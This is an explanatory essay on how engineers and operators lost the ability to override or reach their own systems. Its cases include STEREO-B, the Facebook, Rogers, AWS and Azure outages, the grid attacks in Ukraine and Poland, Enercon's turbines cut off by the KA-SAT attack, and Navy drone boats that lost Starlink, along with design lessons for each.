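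Engineers tested this beforehand by deliberately staying silent for three days. STEREO-A passed the test. STEREO-B restarted on schedule on 1 October 2014, sent a weak signal and then went silent. NASA (2015) reconstructed the probable sequence of events. After the restart, the camera that finds the craft's orientation from the stars could not get a fix, so the software turned on the gyroscopes. They failed within seconds and gave false readings of rotation. The software tried to cancel this rotation with the reaction wheels and then the thrusters, which set the craft spinning. That left the solar panels edge-on to the sun, and the battery would have drained within hours. Engineers picked up a signal again in August 2016 (ROOM, *NASA Makes Contact with STEREO-B Spacecraft*, 2016), but they soon lost it and never recovered the spacecraft.

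The timer forced a restart that a healthy spacecraft did not need, though it did not break the gyroscopes, which were already old. It was also far too slow for the emergency that followed, because the battery lasted a few hours and the next restart was three days away. No single setting would have suited both situations. NASA's review recommended that future designs let controllers change the timer or turn it off. Controllers would then have to remember to turn it back on, and anyone who took control of the channel could also turn it off.

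## Facebook in 2021 and other networks that shut out their own engineers

On 4 October 2021, a faulty command cut off Facebook's data centres, taking Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline. Unlike Galaxy 15's operators, Facebook's engineers could drive to their machines, but they still needed about six hours to reconnect the data centres.

### How one command disconnected everything

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later that month, keeps most of its computers in very large data centres. Smaller sites around the world connect the data centres to the public internet. When somebody opens the app, the phone contacts the nearest small site, which fetches the person's feed from a data centre over the backbone, the company's private network of fibre-optic cables. Machines called routers direct the traffic.

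To find the small site, the phone first sends a name such as facebook.com to a name server, which returns a numerical address. The name servers have numerical addresses too, and other networks need to know how to reach them. Facebook's small sites therefore announce to neighbouring networks that they can deliver traffic for those addresses, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. If a site withdraws its announcement, traffic stops arriving, even if the machines there still work.

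The day after the outage, Facebook (2021) published a detailed account. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure the backbone's available capacity took down every connection in it. The company had a tool that checked commands for such mistakes, but a bug stopped it from blocking this one. Facebook did not describe the command or the bug further, and a spokesman told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add. An earlier, shorter post by Facebook (2021) ruled out an attack.

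Facebook had designed its name servers to withdraw their announcements if they lost contact with the data centres. This lost-link behaviour is sensible when one site has a broken cable, because users then go to another site. But when the backbone went down, every site lost contact at once, and all the name servers withdrew their announcements. They were still running, but nobody outside could reach them. Cloudflare, a company that delivers other firms' websites, compared the effect in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* to someone having "pulled the cables" from the data centres.

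The withdrawal made little difference to the public, because the app could not have fetched anything over a dead backbone anyway, as Network World's *Facebook outage was a series of unfortunate events* points out. It did far more harm to the engineers, whose tools used the same name servers.

Microsoft had a similar problem with health checks five years later. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes a service in Sweden that ran as many copies of one program. An automatic check restarted any copy that could not connect to a database. On 29 September 2026, a surge of requests used up the available connections, so healthy copies failed the check. Each restart left fewer copies to handle the load, and more of them failed. The database was healthy throughout. The trouble lasted almost six hours and ended 18 minutes after engineers changed the check so it no longer needed a remote connection.

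### Locked out of the network and the building

Facebook's engineers normally repaired the network remotely through the network itself, but they now had no connection to the data centres. Many of their tools for investigating the outage had also stopped working without the name servers. Staff also lost email and internal messaging, and their badges no longer opened the office doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

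The company had out-of-band access for this kind of emergency, but that was down too, and its posts did not explain why. In a thread called *FB Outage AAR I* on a mailing list for network engineers, one engineer guessed that staff had no list of the backup equipment's numerical addresses and relied on the name servers to look them up. If that is right, the backup cables may have been working, but staff could not find the addresses they needed while the name servers were down. The two routes must have shared some dependency, like the telephone lines that all ran through one relay station in 1961.

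So Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. These buildings are hard to enter, and the company had made the routers difficult to alter even with physical access. It took extra time to activate the procedures that let engineers in to work on the equipment. Only then could they confirm what was wrong and restore the backbone.

*How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, by Meta's Richard (2022), puts the whole outage at about six hours, while Network World puts it at seven hours and five minutes. Services came back at different times, which may explain the difference.

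Facebook restored its services gradually after the backbone returned. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden jump back could have damaged electrical systems and overwhelmed the caches, which hold copies of popular data so that the main databases don't have to answer every request. Engineers had practised this kind of restart in what the company calls storm drills, in which they deliberately take a service or a whole data centre offline, but they had never practised losing the entire backbone.

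### A crowded network at Google

Google's engineers still had a working network during an outage on 2 June 2019, but it was too congested for their tools to work properly. According to Google Cloud (2019), software that schedules maintenance was supposed to stop some programs at one site. Because of a bug and two wrong settings, it also stopped the programs that control Google's network at several other sites.

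Google had designed the network to "fail static", meaning it would keep using its last instructions if the control programs disappeared. It did so for several minutes. Then the routes between some sites lapsed, and traffic crowded onto the remaining links.

An alarm reached the engineers within two minutes, but their tools competed with customers' traffic for the same links. Their backup plans included travelling to secure facilities and giving less important traffic a lower priority. They found the cause and halted the maintenance software after 76 minutes. By then the control programs' configuration data was gone, and rebuilding it took much of the afternoon. Full service returned four hours and 25 minutes after the incident began.

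This channel was saturated, and preparing for that costs a company less than preparing for a severed one. It can reserve a small share of each link for its engineers. Google also planned to store the configuration where it would survive, and to let the network run for longer on its last instructions, but during that time nothing would redirect traffic if a cable broke.

### Rogers and its employees' phones

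At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, deleted a filter from some of its routers. The filter had limited how much routing information those routers passed to the network's core routers. Without it, the core routers received more than they could process and began to crash within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service in an outage of about 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian regulator.

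The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk formula lowered the rating after each successful phase. By the sixth phase the rating was "low", so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from higher up. The earlier successes were weak evidence that this change was safe, and the industry normally treats changes of this kind as dangerous.

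The management network Rogers used to repair its equipment ran over the same core. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Most employees also used Rogers for their mobile phones and home internet, so the people who were supposed to assemble in an emergency were hard to reach. Staff got to the operations centre after about two hours. Nearly five hours in, Rogers began sending SIM cards from rival companies to its remote sites so the people there could make calls.

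Without the routers' error logs, the engineers could not find the cause for about 14 hours. They had made several changes that night and at first concentrated on the wrong routers. They also did not know at first whether somebody had attacked them. At 6 a.m. the chief technology officer called his counterparts at two competitors to tell them about the outage and warn them of possible cyberattacks.

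Many Rogers customers could not call 911, even where a competitor had good coverage. A phone that loses its own network will normally use any other available network for an emergency call. But Rogers's radio towers were still transmitting, so most phones stayed connected to them, although a signal did not mean that a tower could connect a call. Removing the SIM card would have let a phone use another network, but Rogers did not tell its customers this.

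Afterwards, Rogers built a separate management network, bought backup links from other companies and equipped its emergency staff with phones that worked on other networks. It confirmed to the regulator that it had taken all the measures Xona recommended, according to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024).

### Amazon's address records

The failures at Facebook and Rogers began when people changed something. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two automated processes at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, together caused a failure in October 2025 without anyone giving a bad command.

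DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. It has hundreds of thousands of address records, so software keeps them up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. On the night of 19 October, in the company's northern Virginia region, two of the copies interfered with each other:

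1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started work, but it ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor reached the record for the database's main address and replaced the new plan there with its own old one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting very old plans, including the one that the first had just put into effect.

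The database's main address no longer led to any server. The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped any Enactor from applying another plan. Amazon ran three Enactors so that the others could carry on if one failed, but the fault was in the records all three shared, and people had to repair those records by hand.

The first Enactor's check worked like a lease with no expiry. If it had expired after a few seconds, the Enactor would have had to check again before overwriting anything, making this accident much less likely.

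The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified it after 50 minutes, but they first had to get some of their own broken tools working, which they did by 1:15 a.m. They restored the records at 2:25. Customers could not open support cases until 2:40. The support system had moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass the program that checks accounts if that program failed to respond. But the program responded with wrong information, so legitimate customers were shut out.

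Repairing the database then caused a second failure. AWS's management software holds a lease on every physical server it rents out and uses the database to renews it every few minutes. During the fault, these leases gradually ran out. Servers with expired leases kept running customers' programs but couldn't take on new work or make certain other changes. When the database returned, a huge number of servers needed new leases at once.

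Suppose a clerk can process ten forms a minute, each form is void after 30 minutes, and 1,000 arrive together. The clerk approves 300 in the first half-hour. The other 700 people then hand in new forms, which go to the back of the queue. The clerk needs 70 minutes to get through the 700 void forms, and by then the new ones are void too. If people keep replacing their void forms, the clerk works constantly but never approves another one.

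The management software got stuck in much the same way, and Amazon had no procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting the software on selected machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again, but other backlogs kept the disruption going until 2:20 p.m. The disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours, and the original fault accounted for less than three of them.

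Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

### Azure in July 2026

Automation can also undo a bad change, possibly faster than a person could, but it needs a way to reach the machines. On 23 July 2026, Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was preparing to repair one optical device in its West US region. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's review of the incident. A defect in the planning software expanded the job to include every optical device on the links out of one data centre. A safety check was supposed to ensure that at least one of two routes stayed open, but it assessed each device separately and passed each removal without assessing the effect of removing them all.

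The region lost its connection to the outside world. An automatic recovery system detected that the devices had failed and tried several times to restore them, but it had to reach them over the connection it was trying to restore. The engineers were slow to suspect the planned repair because it had not gone ahead and the physical links still looked healthy. Traffic stopped at 14:44 UTC, according to Barua's *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*. Engineers began reversing the change three hours later and finished in 41 minutes. All services had recovered by 19:41.

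A rollback can avoid this problem if it runs on the device itself. Xona describes a router setting, which Rogers had not turned on, that applies a change provisionally and restores the old configuration unless the engineer confirms the change within a set time. An engineer whose mistake cuts the connection cannot confirm the change, so the router restores the connection without any message from outside. The setting can't catch a mistake that shows up only after the engineer has confirmed the change, and Xona was not sure it would have helped Rogers.

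Some Azure gateways, which connect customers' offices to the cloud, did recover this way on 30 September 2026. They had restarted and could not fetch their settings from an overloaded control service. After trying for about 30 minutes, they loaded the last working settings from their own storage and reconnected. Engineers were still working on the control service nearly four hours later.

In a larger outage on 12 and 13 November 2026, Microsoft's own staff lost email, as did its customers, according to Weise's *Inside Microsoft’s rush to get back online after a Global Outage*. FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft apologizes for nationwide outage, but what took so long?* reports that Microsoft blamed an error in a network upgrade and promised a full report.

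An outage at Cloudflare on 20 February 2026 was easier to stop because the engineers could still use their controls. Cloudflare had written a task to remove customers' address blocks that were waiting for deletion, but a bug made the task request the list of all the blocks and begin deleting them. Tuber and Trumic report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks when an engineer shut it down, 50 minutes after it started. Some customers could restore their own routes from Cloudflare's control panel, but the last repairs took until late that evening.

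### Keeping the override separate

An override must not depend on the system it overrides. Everyone at these companies presumably knew that, and Facebook and Rogers had both built systems for reaching a broken network. But an override has many parts. An engineer who wants to restart a distant router may need a cable, an address, a password check, a working laptop, a colleague who answers the phone and a way into the building. If any of these depends on the failed network, the engineer is locked out.

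Such dependencies are also easy to add by accident. If somebody moves the backup system's passwords to the company's main login service so that staff have one fewer to remember, the backup will still work on ordinary days but fail whenever the login service does.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes this problem in two outages in November and December 2025. The company protects its internal tools with its own security products, and in both outages those products kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. In November, customers who weren't already logged in to the control panel were locked out too, because its login page used a Cloudflare test to tell people from bots, and the test was down. Those customers could not change their settings to avoid the outage.

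Cloudflare had emergency access procedures, but only a handful of people could use them, and the procedures gave access to only a few tools. It has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and reports that more than 200 people practised using them on 7 April 2026. A drill like that is probably the best way to find a hidden dependency, provided it actually switches off the main system. Xona took Rogers's missing backup links as a sign that Rogers had not practised its disaster plan thoroughly.

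Attackers can exploit any additional way into a system, and intruders in power grids have taken over the operators' own controls. An emergency entrance can be especially tempting because it reaches the most important equipment and few people notice who uses it. Facebook still accepted this argument after the outage, writing that its security hardening had slowed the recovery but that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

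Whether Facebook was right depends on how often outages and break-ins happen and how much harm they do. Suppose that such an outage happens once in ten years and that an easier way in would shorten it by four hours, saving an average of 24 minutes a year. Suppose also that the easier way in adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a break-in as harmful as 1,000 hours offline. That risk is equivalent to an average of one hour offline a year, which is more than the saving, so the company should not build the easier way in. For a telephone company, an hour offline might do three times as much harm because people cannot call an ambulance, while a break-in does the same harm as before. The saving is then equivalent to 72 of Facebook's minutes offline, and the telephone company should build it.

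Some remedies help engineers recover without adding another way into the network, so they give an outsider little to attack. Examples are a printed list of equipment addresses, a SIM card from a rival carrier and a router that undoes unconfirmed changes. Information stored locally can be out of date, though. An office door that keeps its own list of valid badges will open for engineers when the network is down, but it will also open for someone whose badge the company cancelled that morning if the cancellation hasn't reached it.

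## Power grids whose operators were locked out: Ukraine 2015 and Poland 2025

Engineers at Facebook and Rogers locked themselves out of their own networks by accident, but attackers deliberately locked out power grid operators in Ukraine in December 2015 and in Poland ten years later. About 225,000 Ukrainian customers lost electricity, most of them for a few hours. In Poland, the attackers wrecked control equipment at some 30 wind and solar sites, but no customers lost power.

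### How a control room operates an empty substation

A substation is a fenced yard where power lines meet. Transformers change the voltage, and circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt the current in a high-voltage line, connect and disconnect the lines. Most substations have no staff. A dispatcher in a distant control room operates them through software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which shows the network as a diagram on a screen. Opening a breaker takes four steps:

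1. The dispatcher clicks on the breaker's symbol and confirms the command.
2. SCADA sends the command by cable or radio to the remote terminal unit, a small computer in the substation.
3. The terminal unit sends a current through a coil in the breaker, which releases a spring that pulls the contacts apart.
4. A small switch on the breaker registers the new position, and the terminal unit reports it to the control room.

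Much of this equipment uses serial cables, an older kind of data connection, so many substations have a converter box that connects it to a modern network. If the converter fails, commands from the network can't reach the serial equipment.

Dispatchers cannot react fast enough to a short circuit, so substations also have protection relays. A relay measures the current in a line and opens the breaker within a fraction of a second if it detects a fault. It needs no command from the control room, so it still protects the line when communication fails.

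A circuit breaker usually stays open or closed until a command or a relay moves it, unlike the contactor in an emergency-stop circuit, which springs open when it loses current. Losing the communication link to a substation therefore leaves the power on or off as it was before. Someone at the substation can still operate the breaker from its control cabinet.

### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

At about 3:35 p.m., breakers began to open at substations of Kyivoblenergo, which distributes power in the region around Kyiv. Attackers struck two other regional companies within 30 minutes. Dispatchers' keyboards and mice stopped working. They could still see their screens and watched somebody else open the breakers, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's response team for industrial control systems.

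The attackers captured the channel by using real passwords and the companies' own remote-access tools, so the substations received valid commands from the expected source. Some commands went straight to the server, bypassing the dispatchers' computers, so unplugging a hijacked workstation would not have stopped them.

ICS-CERT counted more than 50 affected substations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) gives a minimum of 27, which must be too low because it also lists 30 at Kyivoblenergo alone.

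The attackers then made the damage harder to undo. They corrupted the firmware in converters at the substations so badly that even the manufacturer could not repair them. Even if the dispatchers had regained control of their workstations, their commands would not have reached the breakers there. E-ISAC and SANS call this "blowing the bridges". The attackers also erased computers, changed passwords and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. One company lost internal telephone contact with its regional offices and substations, and thousands of bogus calls flooded a call centre.

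The attackers opened the breakers before destroying the converters, so the breakers stayed open. If they had destroyed the converters first, the breakers would have stayed closed and the power would have stayed on.

Crews went to the substations and restored power by hand. Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations were out for three hours. The outage at Prykarpattyaoblenergo, in western Ukraine, lasted six hours, according to the headline of a Ukrainian news story that E-ISAC and SANS cite. Remote control took much longer to recover. On 7 March 2016, almost eleven weeks after the attack, ICS-CERT reported that all three companies were still operating with restrictions.

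The Ukrainian companies' networks were automated enough for an intruder to open dozens of breakers remotely, and the companies had no plan for such an attack. ICS-CERT credited their quick recovery to their experience of running the networks manually, and warned that American companies generally relied more on automation.

The American team based its account on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations and could not examine the technical evidence itself. The SANS investigators saw some of that evidence and considered the attack confirmed. The US government later blamed the Russian state, according to an update to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the public version of the alert.

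### Cutting off an intruder

CISA advised companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". An operator who is losing control of the mouse to an intruder can cut every remote connection, but the control room then can no longer monitor the network or operate it remotely. The relays keep working and the breakers stay as they are, so any that the intruder has already opened stay open until a crew arrives.

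So dispatchers have to cut the connection early, and they need permission to do it without first proving that an attack is under way. E-ISAC and SANS recommend rehearsing this step. They also suggest that remote connections close automatically after a set time.

They also suggest limiting what each workstation can do. If one can operate only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones, an intruder who takes over a single workstation can black out only half the area. But a dispatcher working alone at night may need to control both halves. Requiring confirmation before a breaker opens also helps, but the confirmation would have to come from a separate device, because an intruder who controls the mouse can click "yes".

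Crews also need to keep an intruder from reopening the breakers they have just closed. Many substations have a selector switch that, when set to "local", blocks commands from the control room, real or forged. Someone then has to stay at the substation or drive back whenever a breaker needs opening or closing.

### Wind turbines without a link, February 2022

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. According to the *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) by Viasat, which owned the KA-SAT satellite, they got into the part of the network used to manage customers' equipment and sent the modems legitimate management commands that overwrote data they needed to connect. The attack was aimed at Ukraine, and the German Foreign Office attributed it to Russia in its *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the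 cyber attack* (2022).

Some of those modems connected wind turbines to Enercon, the German company that made and maintained the turbines. Enercon lost its normal remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, totalling 11 gigawatts of capacity. The company's statement, which the industry site Evwind reposted, does not limit them to Germany, though press reports often call them German turbines.

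The attack did not stop any turbines, and they kept generating in automatic mode. A modern turbine's own controller turns it into the wind, adjusts the blades and shuts it down if something goes wrong. But Enercon could no longer restart a turbine after a fault without sending a crew. If each turbine had a fault that needed a reset once every 100 days, 58 turbines would stop each day. If crews could reach only 40 a day, more than 400 turbines would be standing still after four weeks.

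The grid operators, who may need to reduce a wind farm's output to protect the network, used separate connections, which Enercon said still worked. The separation protected the more urgent of the two overrides. Waiting a week to reset a turbine costs its owner money, but grid operators may need to cut output within minutes.

Enercon reconnected the wind farms site by site. By 22 March it had reconnected 677, and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, more than 95 percent of the turbines were back online, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Viasat said a factory reset would fully restore a disabled modem, but it found that sending a new one was often quicker, and it shipped nearly 30,000.

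Enercon noted that many of the wind farms had no backup link, and it planned to sell them one that used the mobile phone network. Such a backup would have helped in 2022, but in Poland in 2025 a similar mobile link let an intruder into a power plant.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

The Polish attack came during snowstorms and freezing weather just before New Year. It hit the substations that connect at least 30 wind and solar farms to the grid. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, the national response team, explains that these substations are unstaffed and that the local grid operator controls them remotely.

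The attackers destroyed or disabled the terminal units. At most of the wind and solar farms, the unit kept restarting and never became usable, and at others the attackers erased its files. They also reset the converters, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them, but the farms kept generating.

Phil Tonkin of Dragos, an American security company that worked on the case, told the press that engineers had developed a way to repair terminal units but some devices were too badly damaged to restore in the field, according to SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*.

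At two of the sites the attackers also disabled protection relays. The owners had left the factory passwords on many devices. Some of the terminal units could check that new software came from the manufacturer, but nobody had turned that feature on. CERT Polska adds that the check itself had a flaw, which the manufacturer later fixed.

Dragos thought that suddenly losing all 30 sites could have disturbed the grid's frequency enough to cause failures elsewhere, according to Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites*. It expected local outages rather than a national one. CERT Polska agreed that the attackers might have been able to stop the farms from generating, but said that losing all of them would not have made the Polish grid unstable at that time. CERT Polska's estimate seems more reliable because it concerns the actual sites on the actual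 day.

The sites kept too few records for Dragos to tell whether the attackers had tried to send commands to the power equipment or had only wanted to break the communication link, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*. Investigators disagree about who the attackers were. CERT Polska named a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, while Dragos and the security company ESET named Sandworm, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, according to The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026).

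### The plant that stopped

The same morning, an intruder stopped part of a plant that generates electricity and supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska took more than three months to work out how, and published its findings in August 2026 in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

At around 7:00, the intruder switched several of the plant's controllers to STOP, which stops a controller from running its program. The intruder then locked them with a password, so the staff could neither restart them nor change the program. Both the STOP setting and the password exist to protect a plant. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down.

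The staff began recovery work at about 7:30. They reset the controllers to factory settings, which removed the intruder's password along with everything else, and reloaded the programs from backups. The plant was soon running again, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The staff could do this because they had physical access to the controllers and undamaged copies of the programs, neither of which a remote operator would have had.

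However, the intruder stayed active in the network until about 10:10. For more than two and a half hours, the staff were restoring machines that the intruder could have stopped again. They did not know this because contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, and everyone assumed that one of them had made a mistake. This was the opposite of the error in 1961, when officers in Omaha took a telephone fault for a possible attack.

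The plant reported the stoppage to CERT Polska only for information, but the team had heard of the other incidents and investigated. Resetting the controllers to repair them had erased some of the evidence, their records, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover these. A plant with people waiting for heat in winter will usually accept that loss. If it has a spare controller, it can install that and keep the locked one for the investigators.

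### A private network with too many doors

The intruder had entered the plant through a private mobile network. Local grid operators rent such networks from phone companies to reach equipment at small power stations. Only devices with the right SIM card can join, and the traffic stays off the public internet. Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026) quotes Marcin Dudek, head of CERT Polska, on "infrastructure that was assumed to be isolated".

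The network was isolated from the internet, but its settings allowed any device on it to contact any other, even though each needed to communicate only with the grid operator's control room. An intruder who had taken over equipment at a wind farm could therefore reach a controller at the heating plant.

The difference grows quickly with size. If 1,000 devices can each contact only the control room, there are 1,000 possible connections. If they can also contact one another, there are another 499,500, and an owner who secures one site well still depends on the security of all the others.

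Grid operators' precautions against intruders were mainly meant to protect the operators themselves. They required commands and reports to travel over a serial link, which makes it harder for someone who has taken over a wind farm to attack the control room. They set no rule for the settings page of the mobile router that carried the traffic, and the sites remained exposed to each other.

CERT Polska recommends blocking connections between the devices and trusting a private network outside the plant's control no more than the internet. Designers of networked safety messages already assume the same of their cables. CERT Polska found the faulty arrangement common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It also wants companies to report unexplained breakdowns as well as confirmed attacks, because this attack came to light only after the plant reported what it thought was a contractor's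 error.

### When a power station should carry on

The Polish wind and solar farms and Enercon's turbines kept running when they lost their communication links. This was the right behaviour, because a grid must at every moment produce almost exactly as much power as its customers use, and a power station that stops upsets that balance for everyone.

If Enercon's turbines had shut down whenever they lost contact, and the wind was producing a third of their capacity, the continental European grid would have lost about 3.7 gigawatts, more than the roughly 3 gigawatts of fast reserve it keeps for sudden losses. Most of the modems dropped off over about 45 minutes, so other power stations could probably have filled the gap in time. An attacker who disconnected them all in one minute could have done much more harm, and would have had to break only a region's modems to black it out.

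If power stations stopped whenever the phone network failed, an accidental local power cut could also spread. Phone masts and network equipment need electricity, and their batteries may last only a few hours. Once the batteries ran out, the masts could fail, which would stop more power stations and cut power to more masts.

A site can keep operating because the relays and the turbine's own controller still deal with the most urgent dangers. If attackers have disabled the relays too, as at two of the Polish sites, a short circuit may continue until a relay further away disconnects it, along with a larger part of the network. It would be safer to shut such a site down until somebody can repair it.

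Relays also fail to detect some dangers. A broken line lying on dry ground may draw too little current to trip the breaker, and firefighters may need a line dead before they can enter a building. Somebody then has to order the power off, and without a remote link, that means telephoning a crew and sending them out by van.

The most common reason to override a working generator is that the wires cannot carry all its power. National Grid's *NGED ANM Guidance* (2023) gives the simplest case, a generator running at full output when local customers are using very little. Network companies used to build bigger lines before connecting such a generator. Now they may connect it sooner and more cheaply if the owner agrees to reduce output on request, which UK Power Networks' *DSO Operations* calls a flexible connection. The generator may then run at full power only if the network company is able to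 withdraw that permission.

The Orkney islands, off northern Scotland, show how this could go wrong. According to an older presentation published by the energy regulator Ofgem, the islands used between 8 and 31 megawatts, and two undersea cables could each carry 20 megawatts to or from the mainland. Suppose that wind farms are producing 45 megawatts on a night when the islands use only 8. The other 37 leave through the cables. If one cable fails, the islands and the remaining cable can take only 28 megawatts, so the wind farms must cut their output by 17. If the control channel has also failed, they keep producing 45, the remaining cable is overloaded, the relays disconnect it, and the islands could lose all their power.

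A better lost-link behaviour here would be for the wind farms to reduce their total output to 28 megawatts, a level that is safe with one cable, after a few minutes without a signal. This would waste up to 17 megawatts of wind power each time the link failed on a night when both cables were working. For a farm on a strong line with plenty of spare capacity, the same rule would waste power for no benefit, so each site needs its own setting.

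The length of the outage also matters, because instructions go out of date. An instruction to run at half power may suit the network at noon but be wrong by evening. Similarly, Google's routers could work for only a few minutes on their last instructions. A site can store a timetable for the next day or two, but in an outage as long as Enercon's eight weeks, the owners would have to keep visiting to update it.

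Someone should choose these settings before the generator connects. In Australia, generators submit a design report describing how their communication system fails safely, according to the *Communication System Failure Guidelines* from AEMO, the company that runs the country's main electricity market.

### How many sites people can run by hand

The Ukrainian companies restored power by operating equipment manually, but this depends on having enough people nearby. Kyivoblenergo restored 30 substations in three hours. If a crew needs 45 minutes to drive to a substation, check it and close its breakers, it can restore four in three hours, so eight crews could restore all 30. Eight crews would need 28 hours to restore 300 substations.

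Remote control appeals to companies largely because it saves money by letting them manage with fewer crews. Suppose the company with 300 substations keeps only four crews and closes some of its depots, so that each visit takes an hour and a half. Restoring every site by hand would then take more than four and a half days of continuous work. In an ordinary year nobody would notice the shortage of crews, because a few faults at a time are easy to handle.

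Owners tend to install the same equipment with the same settings at every site, so an attack that works against one site will often work against the others, and attackers can hit many at once. Small wind and solar farms are especially exposed. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* cites their tight budgets and heavy reliance on remote access, and notes that many are too small to fall under the security rules for large power stations.

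Spare parts pose the same problem. If a company has 300 terminal units and each lasts 30 years on average, about ten fail in a year, and three spares might be enough. If an attack destroys 30 in one morning, the company needs ten times as many, and other companies may be ordering the same model at the same time. E-ISAC and SANS suggest arranging to borrow from other companies and preparing to run the network as separate islands, so that crews can restore one area at a time while the rest waits for parts.

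When remote control fails, a crew can close a breaker or set a wind farm to a fixed limit and then leave. But adjusting that limit every few minutes as the wind and demand change requires someone to stay at the site and take instructions by phone. Covering 30 farms around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take at least 90 people, before allowing for days off. As more power comes from small sites, crews can take over fewer of the grid's daily adjustments.

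A company can keep some of this ability if it is willing to pay for it. It can give priority to the few substations that feed hospitals, waterworks and its own control room, make sure a crew can reach each of them quickly, and have crews practise switching with the control system turned off. Crews would also need a telephone that works without the company's network, because closing a breaker without asking the dispatcher may send current into a line that somebody else is repairing.

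## Military drones and boats that lose their radio link

When a navy loses its radio link to uncrewed boats in wartime, it may have nobody within a hundred kilometres of them, whereas a power company can send a crew to a substation that loses its link. The enemy may also have cut the navy's link on purpose.

### The Starlink outage of August 2025

In August 2025, the US Navy was testing about two dozen uncrewed boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide. The boats drifted and the test stopped for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report that draws on internal Navy documents. The Navy wants the boats for a possible war with China.

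Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so an enemy would have to destroy a great many to break the network. But they all depend on one company's software. SpaceX vice-president Michael Nicolls had blamed a worldwide outage the month before on a failure of the internal software that runs the core network.

The Navy already knew from testing boats and flying drones together in April 2025 that Starlink struggled with the amount of data needed to control several vehicles at once. A Navy safety report on those tests also found fault with radios from one supplier and a network system from another, so neither was a dependable fallback.

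The channel was saturated in April and severed in August. A saturated channel can mislead an operator, because video still arrives but may be out of date. Suppose 24 boats each send 5 megabits of video a second, or 120 in total, over a shared connection that carries 100. If the network stores the surplus instead of discarding it, the queue grows by 20 megabits every second, and after a minute the newest picture arrives 12 seconds late. A boat at 30 knots covers about 185 metres in that time. A stop command travels the other way and might still arrive promptly, but the operator would be steering by an old picture. Cutting each boat's video to 4 megabits a second would prevent the delay, because the total would then be only 96.

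The company that runs a network can also cut it off deliberately. Marine Link cites an earlier Reuters report that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory. In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine limited the service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which disconnected those Russian units had been using.

Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare specialist at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That may be right, as long as the boats respond sensibly when an outage happens.

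### Hold, climb, return, land or continue

The boats off California drifted for an hour with no reported harm. A one-knot current carries a drifting boat one nautical mile in that time, so near rocks or a shipping lane it would be better for the boat to use its engine to hold its position or go to a meeting point.

A stopped boat can also get in the way of others. In a different test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another boat hit it from the side and jumped over its deck, Reuters reported. If some boats in a fleet lose their link and stop, the rest need to know where the stopped ones are.

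In a war, someone could tow a stopped boat away. In August 2022, an Iranian ship tried to tow away an American sailing drone in the Gulf and released it only after a US Navy patrol ship arrived.

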